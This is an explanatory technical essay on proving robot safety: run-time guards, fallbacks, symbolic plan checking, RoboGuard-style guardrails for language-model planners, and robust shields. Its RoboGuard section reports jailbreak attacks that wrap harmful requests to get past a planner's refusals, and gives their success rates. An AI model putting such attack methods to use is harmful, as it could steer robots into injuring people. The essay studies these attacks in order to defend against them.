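Hobbs and colleagues cite a requirement in commercial aviation that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, by the 3/n rule. Regulators can instead approve conventional software based on a controlled development process in which engineers trace requirements to the code, but engineers can't do this for a neural network because it has no readable code.

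*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the international standards body ASTM, describes an architecture for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards. It uses run-time assurance, the aviation term for this kind of guard, as an alternative to design-time assurance. The protected controller can be conventional off-the-shelf software or a learned policy, and the standard's listed keywords include deep neural networks and reinforcement learning.

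The guard's components must meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment. A developer can therefore leave the network unassured but has to build the monitor, the switch and the fallback to a high standard. The paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the revision that led to the 2021 text had authors from the US aviation regulator and Boeing, so the approach has support beyond universities. But F3269 provides a method and contains no evidence that any particular network is safe behind a guard.

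The standard also covers aircraft with several fallbacks, such as one that avoids the ground and another that keeps the aircraft out of forbidden airspace. Both may have to act at once, so proving that each works alone does not prove that they work together. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft may cross into forbidden airspace as it climbs away from the ground. A single system that considers both dangers together can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

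### Robots with no safe stop

All these designs assume that a safe action exists. A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually brake its joints and hold still, but even stopping can do harm. An arm that has pinned someone against a wall keeps them there when it stops. A mobile robot may halt in a doorway during a fire, and a machine lifting a patient may leave the person hanging. Aircraft engineers handle some of these cases with interlocks, which block a fallback in conditions where it would be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a robot physically connected to another, which it could damage by moving suddenly. On the patient lift, an interlock prevents the dangerous stop, but someone still has to design a safe alternative, such as lowering the patient slowly onto the bed.

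A drone can hover only until its battery runs out, so the backup set must be a place to land. The recoverable region then includes only states with enough charge to get there. Hobbs and colleagues treat fuel this way in a spacecraft example. An aeroplane that cannot hover can fly in a safe circle, but it will also run out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that most guards check only for nearby dangers such as collisions. Its framework also checks whether a command leaves a vehicle with enough of its budget to complete its route without entering restricted areas.

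Wheeled robots can't always stop safely either. A robot that brakes at 3 m/s² tips forward if the height of its centre of mass is more than about 3.3 times the horizontal distance from there to the front wheels. With a centre of mass at 0.9 m, the front wheels must be at least 0.28 m ahead of it. A taller or narrower robot has to brake more gently, so it needs a larger gap to stop in.

The problem is worst for a walking humanoid, because an emergency stop that makes a fixed arm safe can make a humanoid fall on someone it would otherwise only have bumped into. A 60 kg humanoid that walks into a person at 1.5 m/s has about 68 joules of kinetic energy. If it cuts the power to its motors instead and collapses, its centre of mass might drop from 0.9 m to 0.2 m, which releases about 410 joules, six times as much.

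A simple model shows what a safe stop requires. It treats the robot as a mass at a constant height z above one foot, so that gravity pushes it away from the foot faster the further it leans. The robot can come to rest over a new foothold if it puts its foot at the capture point, which lies

x + v/ω, with ω = √(g/z),

ahead of the present foot. Here x is how far the mass is ahead of that foot, v is its forward speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of 0.9 m, ω is about 3.3 per second. A robot walking at 1 m/s with its mass directly above its foot has a capture point 0.30 m ahead. But the robot cannot move its other foot there instantly, and meanwhile the capture point moves away, growing by the factor e^(ωt). After 0.3 s, it is 0.82 m ahead.

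The recoverable region therefore depends on how far the robot can step, how quickly it can move its leg and whether the floor is clear where the foot must land. If 0.82 m is too far, the robot needs several steps, each with its own free foothold. A full model would also include the ankles, the arms and the robot's rotation, which can all help it recover, and slippery ground, which can make recovery harder.

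This fallback also shares its motors, battery and balance sensors with the policy it replaces. Many industrial arms have brakes that close when power fails, so a power cut triggers their fallback. In a humanoid, a power cut disables both the policy and the fallback. Premise 4 therefore depends on the reliability of the hardware as well as the geometry of the next step.

### Choosing the least harmful fallback

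One reply is that a fallback can be useful even if it isn't harmless. A humanoid that can't avoid falling could bend its knees to lower its centre of mass, turn away from a person and land on padded parts. Hobbs and colleagues note that when a collision is inevitable, steering back towards the safe set isn't always the best response, and they mention a method that minimises damage instead.

This is sensible engineering, but minimising harm sets no upper limit on it. The least harmful fall on a crowded staircase may still injure several people. To recover a guarantee, the designers need to set a maximum acceptable harm, H. Let J(x) be the worst harm that the fallback could cause from state x under the environment model. The monitor lets the policy continue only if J will still be at most H when the fallback can next take over. By the same argument as for the braking robot, no takeover then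 causes more harm than H. Setting H to zero gives the original guarantee.

Users need to know how the new theorem is weaker. H limits the harm from each takeover, not the total over the robot's life, so a robot that falls, gets up and carries on can cause that much harm repeatedly. Someone also has to measure harm on one scale, although a broken robot, a blocked exit and a bruised child have no common unit. Designers also need a model of the impact, which is harder to build than a model of braking because a fall involves many contacts in quick succession, and small differences in posture can change which part of the robot hits what. The fallback would probably be a learned policy too, since there is no short formula for how a machine with dozens of joints should fall. Checking one simulated fall before each command would then do little to predict the actual fall.

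A designer can avoid much of this by promising only that the robot never falls on a person, rather than that it never falls. A humanoid 1.7 m tall that topples about its feet can hit anything within roughly 1.7 m, and a recovery step of 0.82 m extends that to about 2.5 m. A guard that keeps people beyond this distance while the robot walks needs no model of the impact, though it must add more room for people who move. This might work in a warehouse aisle, but it cannot work for a robot that helps someone out of bed. The designers of that robot have to prove either that it stays upright or that it falls gently enough to be safe.

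## Symbolic planners and logical checks on robot plans

A robot can put a bowl with a metal spoon in it into a microwave and press start without moving too fast or coming near anyone. Barrier filters and braking fallbacks would permit each movement, because the danger comes from the combination of steps. Preventing this requires checking the plan, the list of actions that a symbolic planner or a language model passes to the robot's controllers.

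### Preconditions and effects

Symbolic planners describe each action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and its effects, the facts that it changes. The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. In plain words, a description of the microwave task might look like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
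| Open the microwave | door closed, microwave off, gripper empty | door open |
| Pick up the bowl | bowl on the counter, gripper empty | gripper holds the bowl |
| Put the bowl in | gripper holds the bowl, door open | bowl and contents inside, gripper empty |
| Close the door | door open, gripper empty | door closed |
| Start the microwave | door closed, no metal inside | microwave on |

Suppose a robot's gripper is empty, the microwave door is closed, and a bowl with a metal spoon in it is on the counter. A language model proposes to pick up the bowl, open the microwave, put the bowl in, close the door and start the microwave. A plan validator, a program that steps through the plan and keeps track of the facts, accepts the first action and records that the gripper now holds the bowl. Opening the microwave requires an empty gripper, so the validator rejects the plan and reports the failed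 precondition. The language model swaps the first two actions, and the new plan passes until the last step, which requires that no metal be in the microwave. The validator rejects the plan again because the spoon is still in the bowl. A plan that first moves the spoon to the counter passes.

If s₀ is the set of starting facts and sᵢ is the set of facts after action aᵢ, the validator proves that the preconditions of each aᵢ hold in sᵢ₋₁ and that the goal holds in the final state. This takes a single pass through the plan, even if finding the plan was hard. A short, reliable program can therefore check plans from an unreliable planner. The proof depends on the starting facts being true and each action having exactly the effects in its description.

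PDDL treats any fact missing from the description as false, and the effect of a missing fact depends on how a precondition is worded. If the description omits that the stove works, an action that requires a working stove fails, which is only inconvenient. If the camera misses a metal spoon, the condition "no metal inside" is treated as true and the validator approves the plan. Wu and colleagues reject PDDL for this reason. Their system's logic treats missing facts as unknown, so the system can stop and ask the user.

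### From a rule to an automaton

Each precondition concerns a single moment, while many household rules concern order. One example is "once the stove is on, do not leave the kitchen until it is off". In linear temporal logic, a common form of temporal logic, this becomes

G(turn_on → (¬leave U turn_off)),

where G means "always", → "implies", ¬ "not" and U "until". The U also requires that the robot does eventually turn the stove off.

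Standard software translates such a formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states that reads the plan one action at a time. The automaton for this rule needs three states, and each entry in the table gives the next state.

| Present state | Turn stove on | Turn stove off | Leave the kitchen | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Off | Off | Off |
| On | On | Off | Violated | On |
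| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The automaton starts in Off and accepts a plan only if it also ends there. If the robot turns the stove on, puts a pan on it and leaves to fetch plates, the third action moves the automaton to Violated, a state that no later action can leave. If the robot turns the stove on, cooks and serves the meal, the plan ends in On, so the automaton rejects it too. The automaton would accept this second plan if a final step turned the stove off.

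The second rejection enforces a liveness property. Guards usually cannot do this, but a plan checker can detect that the stove is still on after the plan's last step. The result holds only if the robot carries out the whole plan.

Language models also write plans as short programs, with instructions such as "if a pedestrian is in view, stop, otherwise drive on". A model checker turns the program into an automaton, combines it with a model of the surroundings and searches every branch for a violation. If it finds one, it returns the steps that led to it as a counterexample, which the planner can use to repair the plan.

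### RoboGuard

Someone has to write these formulas for each environment, because a formula about the stove in one kitchen is useless in a warehouse. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system in which a language model writes them while the robot operates. The designer supplies general rules and a list of the robot's commands. As the robot moves, it builds a map of regions, the connections between them and the objects in each. The language model reasons about how each rule applies to the current map and writes temporal-logic constraints. For a rule about avoiding hazardous areas and a map that contains a construction area, it would write G ¬goto(construction_area_1).

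This language model never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot prompt it to drop a rule. The separate language model that plans the task lacks this protection.

A second component combines all the constraints into one specification, φ_safe, and translates it into an automaton that checks the proposed plan. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, the component discards the plan and returns φ_safe alone. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but the published algorithm can only accept or reject the plan as a whole.

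Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies the safety constraints φ_safe, whatever plan the language model proposes. They don't prove that the constraints are right, and these come from a language model that can misjudge the scene. They acknowledge that safety depends on how well the inferred specification matches the designer's understanding of safety.

The RoboGuard evaluation covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person. Each behaviour had ten phrasings, and each phrasing ran in three simulated environments, for 210 trials per attack. The environments came from maps of real buildings and an office park, with regions and objects added or removed at random. GPT-4o served as both the planner and the protected model. The attacks wrapped harmful requests in text designed to get past the planner's own refusals.

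| Type of request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe task, completed | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful request made directly, carried out | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Strongest attack prepared without access to the guard, carried out | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Attack with full access to the guard's internal state, carried out | not tested | 5.2% |

The 2.3% is about five of 210 trials. Given the theorem, Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to missing or wrong constraints. In some trials, for instance, the protected model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In the office-building scenes, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when the model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints, compared with 12.8% when it wrote them directly.

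On a real wheeled robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it, though the true success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%. In one of these runs, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard imposed no constraint and let the robot explore. After the robot found a person, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint that kept it from driving at them.

RoboGuard did much worse in an independent test on household tasks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested it on 300 unsafe instructions involving hazards such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. Averaged over five attacks, the share of episodes that ended in the intended harm fell only from 47.7% without RoboGuard to 23.9% with it. RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of episodes, so its interventions cannot explain the whole 24-point fall. These results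 do not contradict the theorem. RoboGuard probably did worse because household hazards depend on what the robot does with objects, whereas the original tests were mostly about where it drives.

### Human-approved rules and learned verdicts

Wu and colleagues have people approve the rules before the robot starts work. A language model drafted rules from safety documents and cited the source sentences, and an expert accepted, corrected or rejected each draft. This produced 92 rules in two days. Their logic engine uses an ontology, a formal dictionary that defines classes of objects and situations. One entry defines an unsafe proximity state as any situation with a person near a running machine. The engine works out the situation each planned step would produce and identifies any that fits such a definition, including combinations that nobody listed.

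The tests on simulated household tasks show how much each part contributed.

| System | Plans with hazardous actions | Tasks completed | Safe tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that reasons step by step | 9.8% | 59.1% | 14.4% |
| The same, with the rules in its prompt | 1.2% | 67.0% | 22.7% |
| Verifier that only rejects plans | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| Verifier that also explains the reason | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |
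| Explaining verifier, document rules only | 11.0% | 57.8% | 15.5% |
| Explaining verifier, hand-written rules only | 1.0% | 70.4% | 23.7% |

Giving the planner the rules produced most of the improvement, and the verifier removed the remaining hazardous plans. The explanations made the system more useful, because a planner told only that its plan had failed often abandoned tasks it could have done safely.

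The last two rows show that a "verified" plan can still be hazardous. The logic engine was equally sound in all four versions, but with only the rules from documents, it let through about as many hazardous plans as the language model produced on its own. The full system also failed to refuse 12.1% of the unsafe tasks, presumably because the planner found a harmless way to carry them out. All these results used scene descriptions that people had checked by hand. The system's own camera pipeline was 76.3% accurate, so the 0% figure excludes errors caused by the robot assigning the wrong symbols to what it sees.

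*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) gives up proof of compliance so that rules can be written in ordinary language. A language model reads a plan and a rule, decides whether the plan complies and explains its decision. A small network then predicts whether a model checker would give the same answer. If it predicts a different answer, RepV reverses the language model's decision.

Yang and colleagues trained the network on 400 plans and 15 rules, each with a formal version. For each plan, they compared the language model's verdict on one of the rules with the model checker's. The network learned to place agreements and disagreements in separate clusters, based on the text of the plan and the explanation. For a new plan, the distance to the nearest cluster centre gives an estimated probability that the verdict is correct. In one example, the language model classified a plan for crossing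 a junction as breaking the rule "always avoiding pedestrians". RepV estimated a 97.1% probability that the plan complied, and the model checker confirmed that it did.

RepV was right in at least 95% of cases for a simulated car and a wheeled robot, and in at least 90% for a legged robot and a drone that it was not trained on. Each of the four tests had 200 combinations of plan and rule, so 90% accuracy means about 20 wrong verdicts. The estimated probability, which Yang and colleagues call a guarantee, holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data. RepV is most useful for new rules and new robots, which can break that condition. Yang and colleagues also define a "safe" plan unusually, as one on which the language model and the checker agree, even if they agree that it breaks the rule.

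RepV is also slower than the model checker, taking about 2.5 seconds per plan instead of less than 0.1. Where a formal version of the rule exists, the model checker's results are exact. RepV makes more sense for selecting training data, where an occasional wrong verdict does little harm. Planners trained on plans that RepV rated highly followed the rules 10 to 20 percentage points more often than planners trained in other ways.

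### The gap between plan and motion

If the rule is "never strike a person" and the plan is "go to the table, put down the cup", an automaton accepts the plan because neither action mentions a person. The plan describes only where the robot ends up, and a navigation program computes the path, so the robot may still hit someone on the way to the table.

Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, found this gap in RoboGuard. The robot's "goto" command automatically chooses the most efficient route, so a plan that contains only "go to the laboratory" doesn't list the regions in between. They ran 14 cases with RoboGuard and the planner from its original tests. RoboGuard's language model correctly prohibited the construction area on all four maps, but in two cases RoboGuard still approved a trip to the laboratory whose shortest route led through that area. Five other cases produced no verdict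 because the planner and the checker expected different formats for the "inspect" command.

Their remedy is an action contract, which lists every route the robot may take through the map when carrying out a command. The checker searches all combinations of the robot's location, the automaton's state and the current step of the plan. With 50 regions, three automaton states and a five-step plan, there are at most 50 × 3 × 6 = 900 combinations. If no combination the robot can reach involves a violation, every permitted route is safe, provided that the contract includes every route the robot might take.

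The checker has to cover all the permitted routes, because checking only one can mislead. In one test, the map had two equally short routes, and only one was safe. If the robot's software can force the navigation program to follow a given route, the checker can also search for a safe one. Das and colleagues ran 90 tests with a forbidden region on the shortest path. The checker found a safe route in 72 of them, and in the other 18 none existed within the permitted length. For fixed prohibitions like these, deleting the forbidden region from the map and finding the shortest remaining path worked equally well in all 90 tests. The checker's search is needed for rules that depend on what the robot has already done, such as "enter this area only after visiting the checkpoint".

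A list of regions still does not specify how close the robot passes to a person within a region. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked plans written by language models, and then their simulated execution, against temporal-logic rules. Of two models since superseded, GPT-5.5 produced safe plans in 89.9% of cases but safe executions in only 67.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced safe plans in 91.9% but safe executions in only 55.0%. The two checks used different simulators and tasks, so the drop is only a rough measure of the gap between safe planning and safe execution. Zhan and colleagues attribute the drop largely to details such as the exact coordinates at which the robot puts things down, and to controllers with no safety checks of their own. Hazards that appeared only during execution included a lit candle close to paper and a phone that might get wet.

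### What a proof across both layers needs

A proof about the plan and a proof about the motion can be joined if every action has a contract that covers its continuous movement. For action i, let Pᵢ be the physical states in which its preconditions hold, Eᵢ those in which its effects hold and Iᵢ those that the rules allow along the way. Under the contract, from any state in Pᵢ and despite any disturbance included in the model, the controller keeps the robot inside Iᵢ until it reaches Eᵢ. If every state in Eᵢ also belongs to Pᵢ₊₁, the next action can always begin, so a robot that starts in P₁ completes the plan without breaking a rule.

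Eᵢ has to include everything that later steps rely on, such as the bowl still being upright in the gripper when the robot arrives. A guard can also prevent an action from finishing. If someone stands in the corridor during "go to the table", a barrier filter stops the robot before it reaches the table. If the next step were "let go of the cup", the robot would then drop the cup on the floor. The software therefore has to confirm each effect before it starts the next action, and replan if the effect is missing.

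*CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) proves a contract of this kind for a robot arm. It divides the positions and velocities of the arm's hand into cells and works backwards from the goal. Each pass adds the cells from which some command is certain to lead into cells already added, without touching an obstacle. This is similar to computing a shield, but it also proves that the robot reaches the goal. Tracking only the hand reduces the arm's fourteen quantities to six, so a grid with ten values for each has a million states instead of 10¹⁴. For a task with several waypoints, the goal region of one stage becomes the starting region of the next, as the chain of contracts requires.

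In simulation, an arm using a conventional planner to find collision-free paths and a separate controller to follow them broke the safety limits in 10% of trials, while CSymPlan had no violations. Narendra and colleagues also ran five trials in each of five scenes on a real arm and report no violations, which rules out only rates above about 11%. Their theorem assumes that the obstacle map is right and that the motors deliver the commanded acceleration within a stated error. It covers only the hand and its tool, so the elbow could still hit someone. The symbols in CSymPlan represent cells in space, not actions such as "put the bowl in", and Narendra and colleagues suggest that a task planner could supply the goals.

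*Patching Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions for Temporal Logic Specifications with Bounded Controls* (2026) splits a temporal-logic task into 16 transitions and gives each its own barrier-based controller. In the simulated drone test, the method planned a path for a point that can change velocity instantly, and the drone's standard controller then followed that path. The proof therefore applies to the planned path and does not cover how closely the drone follows it. A survey, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), describes a related approach that rejects a language model's plan if carrying it out would take the robot outside a precomputed safe set.

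Contracts are hardest to prove for learned skills. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) trains each skill together with a forecast of its symbolic effects, so that a planner can combine skills in new ways, but the forecast is also learned and can be wrong. In *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a contract that links sensor readings and commands to logical statements, and revises it whenever a model checker finds a counterexample. Plans based on the revised contracts met 97.2% of the formal specifications for a ground robot and a drone. Even a plan that passes every check is safe only if the language model has linked the statements to the right readings.

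A designer can still secure part of the contract for a learned skill. A guard can keep the robot inside Iᵢ without any proof about the network, and sensors can check whether the robot has reached Eᵢ. The screw-fastening design by Wickramarachchi and colleagues, which they have not tested experimentally, follows this pattern. The tightening step keeps to its torque limit and aborts if the torque rises too steeply as the screw turns, a sign that the screw has gone in crooked. The robot then backs the screw out, realigns it and tries again, or calls for help.

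## When the model of the robot and its surroundings is wrong

A theorem about a robot that brakes at 3 m/s² does not apply to one that brakes at 2 m/s². Suppose the braking robot moves at 1.5 m/s and its guard applies full braking at 0.375 m from an obstacle, exactly the proved limit. On a wet floor the wheels slip and the robot slows at only 2 m/s², so it needs 0.56 m to stop. Its squared speed when it reaches the obstacle is v² − 2ad = 2.25 − 1.5 = 0.75, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.87 m/s even though every step of the proof was correct.

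Driving more slowly does not remove the error, because the proved gap shrinks with the square of the speed. A robot that uses its whole margin on this floor always reaches the end of that gap with a third of its initial kinetic energy, or 58% of its initial speed.

### Paying for the worst floor

The simplest repair is to assume the weakest braking that the floor might allow. Mitsch and colleagues proved their theorem for all values of braking power, so an engineer can lower the assumed value from 3 to 2 without a new proof. The robot must then keep more distance or move more slowly.

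| | Braking at 3 m/s² | Braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Gap needed at 1.5 m/s, no delay | 0.375 m | 0.563 m |
| Gap needed at 1.5 m/s, one decision every 0.1 s | 0.705 m | 0.975 m |
| Speed allowed at a gap of 0.705 m, one decision every 0.1 s | 1.5 m/s | 1.21 m/s |

Where space is tight, the lower speed makes each metre take 24% longer, even on dry days, because the guard has no information about the floor. The margin is sufficient only on floors where the robot can brake at least as hard as assumed. If spilled oil cuts braking to 0.5 m/s², a robot that starts braking 0.563 m away from an obstacle still hits it at 1.3 m/s.

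A barrier filter can include the same allowance in its condition. Let the real acceleration be u + w, where u is the command and w is a disturbance of at most 1 m/s² in either direction. A robust filter accepts only commands that satisfy ḣ ≥ −α(h) for every permitted w.

The old barrier, h = d − v²/6, fails this test. At its edge, full braking with w = 1 gives ḣ = −v + 2v/3 = −v/3, so no available command is good enough. The designer has to move the edge outwards, to h = d − v²/4. With α(h) = h, the robust condition is then

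u ≤ 2(h/v − 1) − 1,

which demands exactly full braking at the new edge. At 1.5 m/s, the robot must now start slowing 2.81 m from the obstacle instead of 1.875 m.

The robot brakes earlier than necessary partly because the model describes the floor crudely. A disturbance of 1 m/s² allows for something pushing the robot forward even while it coasts, which a wet floor doesn't do. If the designer instead limits braking in the model to 2 m/s², the filter protects the same region and the robot can hold its speed until 2.06 m. An engineer who understands why the model is wrong can therefore get the same safety with much less early braking.

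A filter that acts early also has some safety margin that nobody has proved. With the original barrier and α(h) = h, a robot that approaches from a distance at 1.5 m/s never has to brake harder than about 1 m/s², so the wet floor makes no difference. With α(h) = 5h, the filter doesn't start braking until the robot is 0.675 m from the obstacle. It soon calls for more braking than the floor can give, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.4 m/s. But the early filter's margin disappears in an emergency, such as when a box falls 0.4 m in front of the robot. Even that filter then calls for almost full braking at once, and the robot hits the box at about 0.8 m/s.

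### Measuring the floor

A worst-case margin restricts the robot heavily when the designer has to guess it. Measurements can replace the guess, but the safety guarantee then becomes statistical instead of absolute.

Suppose engineers make 300 emergency stops on floors like those where the robot will work, and the weakest stop decelerates the robot at 2 m/s². By the 3/n rule, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of stops on such floors are weaker. A robot that makes 50 hard stops a day could still have a weaker one every two days on average, though it would hit something only if it had used nearly all its margin. To lower that limit from 1% to one in a million, the engineers would need three million test stops. The calculation also assumes that the test floors are a fair sample of the floors where the robot will work, and a change of floor polish can make that assumption false.

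For more complicated machines, engineers fit a whole function instead of one number. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts how the robot will respond and attaches an error band to each prediction. The band is narrow near past measurements and wide elsewhere. The filter enforces the barrier condition for every response within the band, so the robot must move more cautiously where it has less data. The band is reliable only if the response varies as smoothly as engineers assumed before collecting any data. A puddle with a sharp edge breaks that assumption. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) criticize one such learning method for depending on this assumption. The method also needs a Lyapunov function, which is hard to construct in practice.

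### Noticing that reality has left the model

A guard can also check the model while the robot runs. The best-known method is ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014. It starts from a model that a theorem prover has shown to be safe and derives a formula that compares two successive measurements. As long as the formula stays true, the model allows each measured change, and the proof covers the robot's measured behaviour. When the formula becomes false, the robot switches to a fallback. The prover also checks the derivation, so an engineer does not have to trust a hand-written monitor.

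For the braking robot, the monitor would compare the speed before and after each interval. After 0.1 s of full braking from 1.5 m/s, the model predicts 1.2 m/s. On the wet floor, the sensor reads 1.3 m/s and the monitor raises the alarm.

If this happens at the proved limit, the alarm is useless because the robot is 0.235 m from the obstacle, needs 0.42 m to stop, and is already braking as hard as it can. A monitor prevents the collision only if it detects the mismatch while there is still room to stop, so the robot might brake briefly as a test whenever it enters a room. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.05 m/s, a test of 0.2 s can tell the two floors apart, but 0.1 s is too short because the possible errors add up to the whole difference between them. The robot could then use the dry-floor margin in dry rooms and the wet-floor margin elsewhere. This fails if the only puddle lies directly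 in front of the shelf, in which case only a permanent wet-floor margin will help.

The tolerance creates a second trade-off. Measurements never match an equation exactly, so the model has to allow a range, such as braking between 2.8 and 3.2 m/s². If the range is too narrow, ordinary measurement noise keeps stopping the robot. If it is wide, the proof has to cover the weakest braking in that range, which brings back part of the worst-case margin.

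Zheng and colleagues want monitors of this kind to cover more than physics. They suggest that robots should track whether their operating assumptions still hold, and respond to a violation by restricting where they go, asking a person for help or handing control to a conservative symbolic policy. Each of these responses also relies on a model, which the violation must not have made wrong as well.

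### Shields built from samples

Shields have a similar problem. A probabilistic shield needs the probability of every outcome of every action, and in practice someone has to estimate these probabilities.

Suppose a robot slips in two of 100 trials of a turn, and the designers accept a risk of up to 5%. The estimated risk of 2% is within the limit, but the standard exact 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 7.0%, so the true risk could well exceed 5%. With 200 slips in 10,000 trials, the interval narrows to about 1.7–2.3%, which is entirely within the limit.

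Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a shield that always uses the bad end. They replace each probability with an interval estimated from samples, which produces a robust Markov decision process. An opponent may choose any probabilities within the intervals, and the shield must keep the robot safe against every choice. Their method keeps the risk budget described earlier, with an allowance q′ for each state that might follow. The new condition is

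max over permitted P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) q′(s′) ≤ q,

where q is the present budget. In the example of the shortcut with a 6% collision risk, a budget of 10% left an allowance of 4.3% for the rest of the trip. If the data show only that the risk lies between 4% and 8%, the shield has to count 8%, and the allowance falls to 2.2%. If the interval reaches 12%, the shield blocks the shortcut.

All the intervals contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, which was 95% in the experiments. If they do, every policy that obeys the shield breaks the safety rule with probability at most p, both during and after training. The remaining 5% is the chance that the dataset as a whole was misleading, rather than a separate risk on each run. If the dataset was misleading, the bound may be wrong for every robot that uses the shield.

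Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the shield allows any policy that is safe for all the probabilities within the intervals. More data therefore steadily reduce the performance lost to the shield.

The experiments covered two versions each of a streaming buffer, a grid with bombs and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every pair of state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the software could build them. With too few samples, for example in a slippery version of Pacman, the intervals were so wide that no shield could guarantee the required level. As the samples increased, the reward approached that of a shield with perfect knowledge. A shield that used plain estimates often earned good rewards but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged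 over three training runs, so the experiments are only a coarse check on the safety guarantee, which rests on the theorem.

One obstacle to using this on a robot is the amount of data it needs. For a model with 100,000 states and four actions, taking 20,000 samples of each state-action pair would require eight billion steps, or about 25 years for a robot that takes ten steps a second. Engineers can leave out of the model whatever is irrelevant to safety, but the robot would still have to visit the dangerous states thousands of times. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore sample from a simulator. The guarantee then applies to the simulator, and if its floors are always dry while real floors are sometimes wet, more samples only narrow the intervals around the wrong value.

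The other obstacle is that a possible event may never occur in the data. No number of samples without a slip can prove that a slip is impossible. The method needs either a complete list of possible transitions or a minimum probability below which no real transition falls. Suppose that minimum is 1%, and the model has 1,000 transitions that share the overall 5% chance of error. An action that always led to the same state would need about 1,050 samples before the shield could rule out an unseen alternative. With a minimum of 0.1%, it would need about ten times as many. The minimum has to be assumed because it cannot be determined from the data.

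*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns intervals for its shield, in a setting where the possible transitions are known but not their probabilities.

### Shields from old records

Sometimes further trials are too dangerous or expensive, and engineers have only a log of what an earlier controller did. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) describes how to compute a shield from such a log, a list of safe and unsafe states, and a list of the possible transitions.

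They put an interval of ±η around each estimated probability, with

η = √(ln(2/δ′) / 2N).

N is the number of times the log contains that action in that state, and δ′ is one transition's share of the total permitted chance of error, which they set at 10%. In one of their tests, an agent crosses a frozen lake with 64 squares, four actions per square and up to three outcomes per action, which gives at most 768 transitions. If the log contains an action 100 times in a given square, the margin is ±22 percentage points. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 48,000 instances of that action in that square.

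The shield permits an action only if the agent could still have a high enough probability of reaching its target without entering an unsafe state, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. The threshold was 80% in three tests and 99% in Pacman. With at least 90% confidence, every permitted action also meets the threshold in the real environment. This guarantee is weaker than that of robust shielding, because the shield doesn't limit the total risk over the whole run. In states where no action meets the threshold, the guarantee no longer holds, and the software chooses from the actions that come closest.

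Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with two existing methods that try to improve on the controller that produced the log, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when there was little data. In Pacman, the largest test, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On the frozen lake with small logs, neither agent reached the goal, but the shielded agent stayed out of the holes while the unshielded agent took unsafe actions. With large logs, the two did about equally well.

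More data narrowed the intervals, so more actions passed the fixed threshold. In some tests, this lowered the performance of the original controller behind the shield, because the wide intervals from a small log had provided an extra safety margin. A designer who tunes the threshold on a small log therefore has to retune it when the log grows.

### Whether a physical model can support a proof

The wet floor problem is part of a larger dispute over whether AI systems can be proved safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues want powerful AI systems to act only through a verifier. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Andrew Dickson disputes both in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He points out that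 no drone comes with a proof that it cannot cause harm, and argues that such a proof would be worth so much money that examples would already exist if it were remotely practical.

Dickson and Nora Ammann disagree first about what a proof covers. Engineers verified the onboard software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but Dickson notes that nobody proved anything about the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so verifying the software doesn't address the other 80%. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model only has to be sound, meaning that everything in it is true. For example, "braking is at least 2 m/s²" can be true of many different floors without describing any of them precisely.

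This answers the demand for a complete physics, and the robust barrier shows that the mathematics works, but not that anyone can prove a model of a given place sound. Ammann's own example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose engineers trained it in simulation. The contact between ball and soft rubber was too hard to model directly, so they approximated it with three extra springs. The robot went on to beat most human players, which is good evidence that such models can be useful. But the approximation has no certified error bound, as Ammann notes, so the example is no evidence that they can be sound. She suggests a monitor and a backup controller to cover the gap.

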